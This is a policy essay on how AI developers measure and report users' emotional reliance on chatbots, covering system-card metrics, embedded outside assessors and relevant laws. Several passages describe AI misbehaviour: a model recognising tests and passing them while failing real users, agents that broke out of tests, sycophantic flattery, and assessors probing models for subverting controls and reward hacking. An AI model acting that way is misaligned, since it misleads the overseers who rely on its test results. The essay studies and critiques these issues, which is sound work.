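A developer that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them. To get the true share, it subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides the result by the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. If OpenAI's 0.15% were an uncorrected share of users flagged by a classifier with the accuracy assumed here, the true prevalence would be about 0.06%. If the false-positive rate were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, every flagged user could be a false alarm. OpenAI reports neither its false-positive rate nor any correction.

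False positives can inflate a metric more when it counts people instead of messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and a developer counts anyone with at least one flagged message in a week. The developer would wrongly count about 0.5% of people who send 50 messages a week, more than three times OpenAI's estimate.

A normal margin of error would not reveal any of these problems either. In a random sample of a million users, the sampling margin on 0.15% is less than 0.01 percentage points, so the estimate would look extremely precise even if most of the flags were wrong.

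Checking the flags is fairly easy, because clinicians could estimate the 57% to within about three points by reviewing 1,000 flagged cases. Finding missed cases is much harder. Only about one unflagged user in 6,700 is a missed case, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users would contain one or two. A developer could have clinicians look mainly at cases that the classifier almost flagged, but this would still miss people who never write about their dependence. A prevalence figure should therefore come with a range and a description of whom the method can't find.

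A repeated estimate can show the direction of change even when its level is uncertain. If true prevalence rose by a third, from 0.15% to 0.20%, the share this classifier flags would rise by about a fifth, which understates the change. The comparison works only if the developer keeps the classifier fixed or also runs any new classifier on the old sample.

### When the test or the grader changes

A model's score can change from one OpenAI card to the next. In the May card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.924 on self-harm and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.913. In the August card, the same two models scored 0.816 and 0.839, which reversed their order. The emotional reliance score for GPT-5.3 Instant also fell, from 0.995 to 0.987. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* notes the usual changes to policies, graders and datasets, and adds that figures for older models come from their latest versions. Any of these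 could have caused the reversal, and a reader can't tell which.

A drop in a safety score sometimes comes from a grading error. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the new model scored 0.868 on hateful content, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The company deserves credit for publishing this explanation, but the case also shows that a grader can make a model look clearly worse when it has broken no rule, and that someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

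A change of format can also hide real progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI had them pick one correct answer. When the test's designers asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Emotional reliance scores above 0.96 could hide differences in the same way.

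Developers need to be able to improve their tests. They could number each version of the test and the grader, keep a fixed set of conversations that they never train on, and run at least one older model on both the old version and the new one. Readers could then separate a change in the model from a change in the test. Anthropic and OpenAI already rerun older models on their current tests, but that alone doesn't make results comparable from one card to the next.

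Even if OpenAI and Anthropic used the same unit and published the same details, their results would not be directly comparable, because their simulated users would still push in different ways and their graders would apply different rules. To rank the companies' models, someone would have to run the same test on all of them with the same grader.

### Hard cases and recognisable tests

A test built from older models' failures tends to make a new model look better than it is, as OpenAI's October 2025 test probably did. OpenAI expected older models to do worse on the jailbreak tests in the Astra card, because attackers had designed the prompts to break those models.

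A model can do worse than its predecessor on hard cases but better in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes test conversations that are typically very long and already contain bad replies from earlier models. In those conversations, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the model before it. In early measurements on live users, it did better, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement.

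Both results could be true, since a model might handle most lonely users better but recover less well once a conversation has gone badly wrong. A card needs both kinds of result. In this case OpenAI gave the direction of each but left out the live rates, which it said had wide error bars. It should have printed the rates with their error bars, because even an imprecise estimate is much more useful to a reader than "an improvement".

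The model may also detect that it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A simulated user who keeps demanding that the chatbot replace all their friends may be easier to spot than a real person who becomes dependent over months. Suppose a model detects half of its tests and passes all of those, but fails 6% of the rest. It would score 97%, but its failure rate with real people would be 6%, twice the 3% that the score implies.

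Nobody has shown that a model's ability to recognize tests has inflated an emotional reliance score. A developer could look for this effect by reporting one score for conversations in which the model's reasoning mentions a test and another for the rest. This would miss cases where the model detects a test but its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

A developer could also check how realistic its simulated users are. For a test of coding agents, OpenAI asked a model to tell real sessions from partly simulated ones, and the model picked the real one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The same check would work for conversations about loneliness, although the tested model might notice clues that the judging model misses.

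### A minimum list

Biology already has a detailed reporting standard. STREAM, proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, has 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Each criterion earns a full point, half a point or nothing. STREAM suits a test with a fixed set of questions, so it covers some of what a card would need for emotional reliance but not all of it:

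| Item | What the card would state | In STREAM? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The rule for a bad reply and the signs of a reliant user, with borderline examples | Yes, as the capability and threat the test concerns |
| Items or samples | One typical test conversation with its verdict, and how the developer chose the cases or users | Partly, as an example item and answer |
| Sample size | The number of scenarios, conversations and messages, with a defined margin of error | Yes, as the number of items and runs, with uncertainty |
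| Grader agreement | How often the automated grader agrees with clinicians, and how often clinicians agree with one another | Yes, though another automated grader can replace the human experts |
| Prevalence | The share of users and conversations affected in a stated period, with the detector's error rates | No |
| Subgroups | Separate results by age, language and amount of use | No |
| Conversation length | The typical and longest length, with scores at different lengths | Not as a separate item |
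| Outcomes | The latest measurements of users themselves, or a statement that there are none | No, because the first version covers only benchmarks |

OpenAI has already published parts of this list. In October 2025, it published its prevalence estimates, an example of a good reply, and the sample size for its clinicians' ratings on emotional reliance, which was 507. It has since added tests for teenagers. On HealthBench, a medical test, OpenAI reports the average length of the model's answers because longer ones tend to score higher. It also reported a detection rate of 97.6% on 21 serious cases from real use for a monitor of misbehaving coding agents, but it has published no such figure for the emotional reliance grader. These details are in different documents and concern different models, whereas STREAM gives credit only for what is in the model report itself, so that readers have the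 evidence in one place.

Grader agreement is the hardest item to interpret. If OpenAI's clinicians judged half of all replies to be bad, two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time. The clinicians' actual agreement of about 74% would then give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Emmerson and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.82 for graders of weapons, hacking and similar risks. The tasks and samples differ, but judging whether a reply encourages dependence may be harder than judging whether it helps an attacker. A developer could report the disagreement directly, for instance by stating that all three clinicians rejected 2% of replies and disagreed with each other on another 6%.

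The metric would have to report results for subgroups, because an average can hide the people most at risk. If the heaviest 5% of users received bad replies 12% of the time and everyone else 1.5%, the overall score would still be about 98%.

The list should also borrow two things from STREAM: a statement, made before the test, of which scores would count as evidence for or against a problem, and a human comparison. Reed and colleagues found that Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. When they added human experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. For emotional reliance, OpenAI could run its grader on replies written by clinicians. If those replies also scored 0.96, a model at 0.961 would have little room to improve on that test, but if they scored 1.0,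 the model's failures would matter more.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM, the biology reporting standard, to three reports from spring 2025 that predate the standard. They chose companies that were already among the most open, but still found seven criteria that no report met. No report included an example question or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Because STREAM assesses only the reporting, a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it well. The list for emotional reliance would have the same limitation, but outsiders could at least see that a test was bad.

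*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives similar reasons for disclosure. Readers need to interpret the results, judge the test's quality, use the test in deployment decisions and, where possible, repeat it.

Eight more items could easily get lost in a 200-page document. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a short card or a full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. A developer could put the eight items on one page and write "about 3 in 2,000 users" next to 0.15%.

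A metric's limits should appear on the same page as its score. Of 21 people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Privacy, gaming and cost

Privacy is a good reason to withhold people's conversations but a much weaker one to withhold rates. In its GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI used de-identified conversations to estimate that about 0.056% of the model's turns might break its harassment policy, before other safeguards are applied. A rate for emotional reliance would reveal no more about individual users, except in very small subgroups, which a developer should merge or omit.

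Clinicians who check a classifier have to read some real conversations, which raises privacy concerns. A developer could ask users for permission, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could instead remove identifying details, but that can distort the results. OpenAI suspects that its de-identification process made models appear to invent facts more often than they did. When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report. The same arrangement would work for real conversations about loneliness.

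The risk that a published test ends up in training data doesn't justify withholding all of it. Reed and colleagues point out that one example gives readers much of the benefit while the rest of the test stays private. Outsiders can also reword published items, as Emmerson and colleagues did. In a blind check, 83% of the sampled reworded items still tested the same harm. The rate was lowest for harmful manipulation, which suggests that cases depending on tone and relationships are harder to reword than requests for a weapon.

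Even if the test is secret, a developer can game the message score by making the conversations longer. Suppose each simulated conversation has 20 replies and one is bad, so the message score is 95%. Adding 40 replies of harmless small talk raises the score to over 98%, although the user still receives the same bad reply. The conversation score stays at zero. Publishing both scores and the conversation length makes this trick easy to see.

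Reporting most of the list would take a developer very little work, because it already knows how many scenarios it ran and how long the conversations were. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Running more simulated conversations also takes little work compared with having experts write new scenarios.

Clinician review costs more. If three clinicians each spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 flagged cases, the review would take 500 hours. A company with a billion weekly users could afford that, and it wouldn't have to repeat the review for every small update if the classifier stayed the same. User studies cost even more and can't keep up with the release schedule, so a card could give the date and results of the latest one.

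A small company with a companion app may not be able to pay for any of this. STREAM allows for that on one criterion, where a developer that hasn't checked its automated grader can still get full credit if it briefly explains why. A small company could similarly say that it has no estimate of how many of its users are emotionally reliant, which would be more useful to a parent than a score of 0.98 with no sample size.

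## Who could hold developers to their disclosures

A developer could publish all eight items in one card and leave them out of the next. It could also publish a bad result and do nothing about it. Some people think public attention will prevent this, because a developer that ignores its own results will lose its users' trust. Others think outside assessors or laws will be needed.

Either way, outsiders first need a promise specific enough that they can tell if the developer breaks it. Such a follow-up commitment has four parts: a measure, a date or trigger, a responsible party and a consequence. For example, OpenAI could promise that its head of safety will publish the share of users with signs of emotional reliance every March, using the same detector each time. It could add that if the share rises by more than a fifth in a year, it will delay changes to ChatGPT's personality and memory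 until it has found out why. If the figure wasn't published by the end of March, everyone would know that OpenAI had broken its promise and whom to ask about it.

OpenAI's rules for weapons and hacking capabilities have all four parts, since they name thresholds, apply before release, assign the decision to the company's leadership and require safeguards. Its promises about psychosocial risk have fewer:

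| Promise | Measure | Date or trigger | Consequence | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study emotional reliance further (GPT-4o card, August 2024) | None | None | None | Two studies with MIT in 2025 |
| Treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch (blog post, May 2025) | None; qualitative evidence can be enough | Each launch | A blocked launch | No stated score for emotional reliance that would block one |
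| Add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests (blog post, October 2025) | A test, with no pass mark | Each model release | None | Mostly kept, with a different test |
| Investigate why simulated and live tests disagreed (GPT-5.6 card, August 2026) | The gap between the two tests | None | None | No findings in the Astra card |
| Improve how it measures and reports results for younger users (Astra card, September 2026) | None | None | None | Later cards kept the under-18 tests |

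None of the five promises names a responsible person or team. The October 2025 promise was the easiest to check, because outsiders could look for the test each time a new model came out. OpenAI kept its 2024 promise even though it was vague, but if it had still published nothing by 2026, nobody could have called the company late.

The May 2025 promise has the opposite weakness, because it states a consequence but not the result that would trigger it. GPT-5.6 Sol produced more bad messages on emotional reliance than the model it replaced, but OpenAI could launch it without breaking the promise because it had never said how bad a result would have to be to block a launch.

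Anthropic publishes no score for emotional reliance, so it has no measure on which to base a promise. One possible measure is how often Claude presents itself as someone's confidant.

Vague claims are common in other areas of AI safety. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that when it comes to the risk of losing control of AI, companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify. Cotra worries that people are talking about "auditing" before there is something to audit.

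### Leaving it to the developers

Developers can correct a voluntary card quickly. OpenAI added six entries to the Astra card's change log in the 26 days after publication. One corrected Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench, because the company had run the test with the wrong settings. Another qualified a claim by adding that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other contexts.

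Legislation is much slower. OpenAI raised the possibility of emotional reliance in August 2024, and California's first mandatory reports from companion chatbot operators are due in July 2027. A law can also lock in a poor test. If legislators had required a test in 2024, they might well have chosen one that scores single replies, and developers might still be optimising for those scores instead of testing whole conversations.

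Voluntary cards can also contain more than the law requires. OpenAI publishes a score for emotional reliance among teenagers, though none of the laws discussed below requires one. If every number in a card created a legal duty, lawyers would have good reason to cut the optional ones.

Developers choose which tests to run, which scores to report and when to publish them. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's evaluation results around the launch, and that the blog post announcing the model was unusually late. According to a disclaimer in the post, the scores were the best the model achieved at any level of effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that this helps its marketing. They added that the Astra card doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran the tests.

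OpenAI has the same freedom with psychosocial results. It dropped emotional reliance from its table of single replies without comment and summarised its live tests without figures. OpenAI also decides what goes in the change log. The entry on HealthBench doesn't give the old scores, and another records that the company removed a chart "to reduce confusion". Someone who first opened the card in October would have to find an archived copy to see what had changed.

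Voluntary promises can also be weaker in the contract than they were in the announcement. OpenAI's plan to let outside assessors work inside the company is a recent example.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. It reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should see the material privately and publish their conclusions.

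Anthropic's terms for independent researchers from METR are fairly generous. Six of them get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it finds a redaction justified.

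Outside reviews tell the public more about some subjects than others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

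Two weeks earlier, a METR review had come out with no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto it. For the review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from an internal report that Anthropic had written. These assessors had weaker rights but published a complete text, probably because they had seen less secret information.

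An assessor could probably publish most of what it found about emotional reliance, apart from anything that identified a user. Anthropic said it made its redactions in the November assessment to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, and knowing the share of users who have become dependent on Claude would help a rival very little.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September 2026, after the company's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for models that work against their developers, and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it runs. The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't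 comparable to an employee's.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics objected to the limits on assessors' contact with OpenAI staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees who aren't on an approved list can contact Apollo's team, but the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

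In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. People could roughly check that pledge because they know roughly what an employee can see. But it set no deadline and no consequence for falling short, so OpenAI lost only some credibility.

### Does any agreement cover psychosocial risk?

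None of the published descriptions lists emotional reliance, loneliness or reinforced delusions as a subject. OpenAI says its first assessments concern alignment and safeguards "for models during training and internal use". This scope excludes emotional reliance almost by definition, because such reliance develops among the public.

The individual assignments fit this description. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six people will spend four months on its assignment, examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. METR will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

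Transluce comes closest to holding a developer to its disclosures. It will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). A manipulation test might cover a model that flatters a user into staying. But Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, not the safety tests that produce its emotional reliance scores.

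METR's two reports on Anthropic, from October and November 2026, covered misalignment and the pace of the company's AI research. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's earlier outside testing had a similar focus. For GPT-5, OpenAI listed long-running autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking as the areas outside groups had examined.

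This choice makes sense for the people who run these programmes, because they were responding to agents that had broken out of their tests. But the lack of a suitable assessor can't explain it, since Transluce published more than 50,000 simulated conversations about mental health three months before its pilot with OpenAI began.

Apollo's assignment could serve as a template. OpenAI has asked it to check four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert control, that models don't do so even under tough tests, that they haven't done so in internal use, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. For emotional reliance, the claims would be that training didn't reward the model for making people dependent, that determined testers can't get it to encourage dependence, that dependence isn't growing among users, and that OpenAI's detector would catch it if it were.

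Only someone with inside access could check the first claim. Outside testers could have found GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but not the reward based on thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. Checking the third claim also requires inside access, because outsiders can't see whether the same accounts show signs of attachment month after month.

### How independent the assessors are

A developer could still use an embedded assessor's reputation to make itself look more trustworthy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that in September OpenAI published four priority areas for assessors and seven principles, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers. It's harder to justify delaying a finding that a chatbot encourages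 lonely people to depend on it, because users could protect themselves if they knew.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce accepts no payment from the company, keeps editorial control and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But OpenAI approves the staff, decides on extra access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

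Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Suppose an employee told Apollo that OpenAI had measured dependence among heavy users and shelved the result. Without independent evidence or confirmation, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, though journalists would then at least know where to look.

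The audit proposal by Brundage and colleagues would go further by letting auditors define their own metrics instead of checking the ones a company picked. It would require auditors to disclose financial ties and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditing and the industry. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The proposal also covers addiction to AI and facilitation of self-harm, which the actual agreements leave out. Its contributors include Steven Adler, who asked OpenAI for regular mental health reports, and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though they don't necessarily endorse every part.

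Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that in practice. They also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. That would matter a lot for a chatbot, since an audit of how GPT-5.5 Instant treats lonely users would have lapsed when OpenAI replaced the model in August.

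Companies have made one collective promise about outside assessment. Anthropic and others pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of fulfilling that pledge. The accord doesn't specify which subjects to assess, so companies can keep it in full without anyone examining emotional reliance.

### What the law requires of models

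The laws that come closest to requiring a system card focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

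The incident also has to be of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model evading its developer's or user's control. It also includes cyberattacks and certain serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides over a year, this would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because the suicides would be separate incidents and making someone dependent isn't on the list.

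For catastrophic risks, the law has all four parts of a follow-up commitment. A large developer must publish a framework with thresholds and, when it releases a model, summarise its risk assessments in a transparency report. It must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

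SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban can cover what a system card says about bioweapons, but not what the same card says about emotional reliance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 concerned "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from certain conduct by the model itself. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act close to California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but gave developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither version covers emotional reliance.

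European law is a little broader. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them and reduce the risk. As Emmerson and colleagues note, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on public health and on society as a whole, but the law doesn't specify which tests would count as evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, gives priority to four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

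Manipulation is the closest of these risks to emotional reliance. But the Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't describe a widower talking to Claude every night. Signatories also have to consider whether their models pose other systemic risks. A developer could decide that emotional reliance is a risk to public health and assess it, or decide that it isn't and not assess it. Most of what a signatory writes goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may not learn what the developer decided.

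The AI Act also presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Hacker and colleagues warn that this threshold could miss smaller systems that are deeply embedded in society. Companion apps are an example, because people can become very attached to a chatbot that runs on a small model.

### What the law requires of products

Laws about products come closer to addressing emotional reliance, but they don't require system cards. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or similar business tasks. Replika clearly fits the definition, and ChatGPT arguably does.

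The duties fall on the operator that offers the chatbot, which may not be the company that trained the model. An operator has to keep and publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. It also has to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. When it knows a user is a minor, it has to remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York has required similar reminders and suicide protocols from companion apps since November 2025.

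From July 2027, Californian operators will also have to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

This is a follow-up duty with a date, a responsible party and a consequence, but its measure is weak. If an operator reports two million referrals in one year and three million in the next, more users may have been in danger, the app may have grown, or the operator may have made its detector more sensitive. A fall would be just as hard to interpret, since the chatbot might be sending teenagers to trusted adults more often and to hotlines less, as Common Sense Media found with ChatGPT. The count would also miss someone who has dropped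 all their friends but never mentioned suicide.

Hacker and colleagues argue that the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the risks it covers include harm to minors and to public well-being. Once the European Commission has designated a service, the company has to assess these risks every year, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. A chatbot company under these rules would be subject to most of the remedies that people now propose for emotional reliance.

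In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information without accusing a company of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement. System cards leave almost exactly these questions open. But the answers go to the agency, which can keep trade secrets confidential, and the inquiry was not mainly about adults.

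The FTC and the states can also sue over deceptive claims, so voluntary statements have some legal force. If a company tells the public that it has cut bad replies by 80% and its own records contradict this, it may have deceived consumers. Unfortunately, this rewards vagueness. A promise to "keep improving" is very hard to prove false, so a company takes on more legal risk by committing to a number and a date.

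| Rule | Applies to | Harms it concerns | What the company has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Model | Catastrophic risk | Framework, report at release, serious incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 2027 | Model | Catastrophic risk | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model | Four priority risks, plus others the developer identifies | Assessments, mostly to the AI Office |
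| SB 243, California | Product | Suicide and self-harm; some risks to minors | Protocol; yearly count of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Product with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Several, including harm to minors and well-being | Yearly risk assessment and audit |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Product | Effects on children and teenagers | Answers to the agency |

The American laws that require a report with each new model don't cover emotional reliance among adults, and the law that covers companion chatbots requires figures about suicide rather than reliance.

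### What each remedy would reveal and cost

Recurring reports on prevalence would fill the largest gap, because they would show whether emotional reliance is becoming more common. They also suit the problem better than system cards. OpenAI published six cards or addenda between July and November 2026, and a person who became dependent over those months would have used several models. A report on the product could cover that person's use of all of them.

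METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how this could work across companies. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information, received a private report and approved what METR could disclose. In the public report, METR assesses companies instead of single models, and it designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model. A version on psychosocial risk could collect the same prevalence estimate from each company every six months. This would be modest work for a large developer, which would mainly need to keep its detector fixed and have clinicians check it. The legal risk would be a larger burden, because plaintiffs could quote a bad figure in court.

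Release thresholds would show whether a developer is willing to delay a product for its users' wellbeing. OpenAI could say that it won't launch a model whose rate of bad messages on emotional reliance is clearly higher than its predecessor's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.1% to 3.9%, the difference between the June model and Sol, it would need about 480 independent messages from each. Testing that many would take little effort, so false alarms would be the greater burden. If each launch had a 5% chance of failing through bad luck, six launches would bring a 26% chance of at least one needless delay.

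A more serious objection is that nobody has shown that these scores predict harm. A company under pressure to pass might train its model to be cold, which would improve its score without protecting anyone. Until a trial tests whether the scores predict harm, a milder consequence for a bad score would be wiser, such as a published explanation and a slower rollout. A developer could reserve blocking a release for blatant failures, such as a model that urges users to give up their friends.

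Incident reporting would reveal the worst cases and what the company knew at the time. It is hard to decide which incidents companies should have to report, because tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide every year even if the product had no effect, and OpenAI doesn't learn of most of these deaths. A workable rule might require a report when a company hears of a death, hospitalisation or serious delusion and finds that its own safety tools had flagged the conversations. The delusions that ChatGPT reinforced in Allan Brooks would have qualified, since he wrote to OpenAI himself. Such reports would need strict privacy protection, and they would miss nearly everyone who is slowly losing touch with friends. The rule might also tempt companies to flag fewer conversations, so an auditor would have to check those tools.

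Giving researchers access to data would do the most to establish causes. With users' consent, a university team could link a year of questionnaires to records of how people used ChatGPT, and see whether heavier use came before or after loneliness. OpenAI and MIT have already combined surveys with usage data, but OpenAI's own staff took part. Under the Digital Services Act, a regulator approves the researchers, so a company can't choose only sympathetic ones. This remedy carries the greatest privacy risk, because few records are as intimate as conversations with a chatbot. Researchers could work on the company's premises and take away only totals, but that would make the work slower and more expensive.

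Independent audits would let outsiders know whether the published numbers are true. An auditor could rerun the detector on old data, look for results the company had left out and check whether a bad score had led to any action. For scale, Apollo's pilot took six people four months, or two person-years. OpenAI could afford that, but the maker of a small companion app could not, and might need only a yearly check of its figures.

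| Remedy | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring prevalence reports | Whether the problem is growing | Causes; people who never write about it | Legal exposure |
| Release thresholds | Whether bad scores change decisions | Harm that scores don't predict | Needless delays; colder models |
| Incident reports | The worst cases and ignored warnings | Slow, undramatic harm | Privacy; an incentive to flag less |
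| Researcher access | Whether use leads to harm | Fast answers | Privacy and secure facilities |
| Independent audits | Whether the company's figures are true | Anything outside the agreed scope | Expert time; doubts about independence |

Prevalence reports should come before audits. An auditor trying to verify Anthropic's claims about emotional reliance now would find no regularly reported figure to check, which is Cotra's worry applied to a different risk. A legislature could require prevalence reports without first establishing cause and effect. California could do so with a small change to SB 243, which already requires operators to report their count of crisis referrals every year. The state could add the share of users who show signs of emotional reliance and the detector's error rates.
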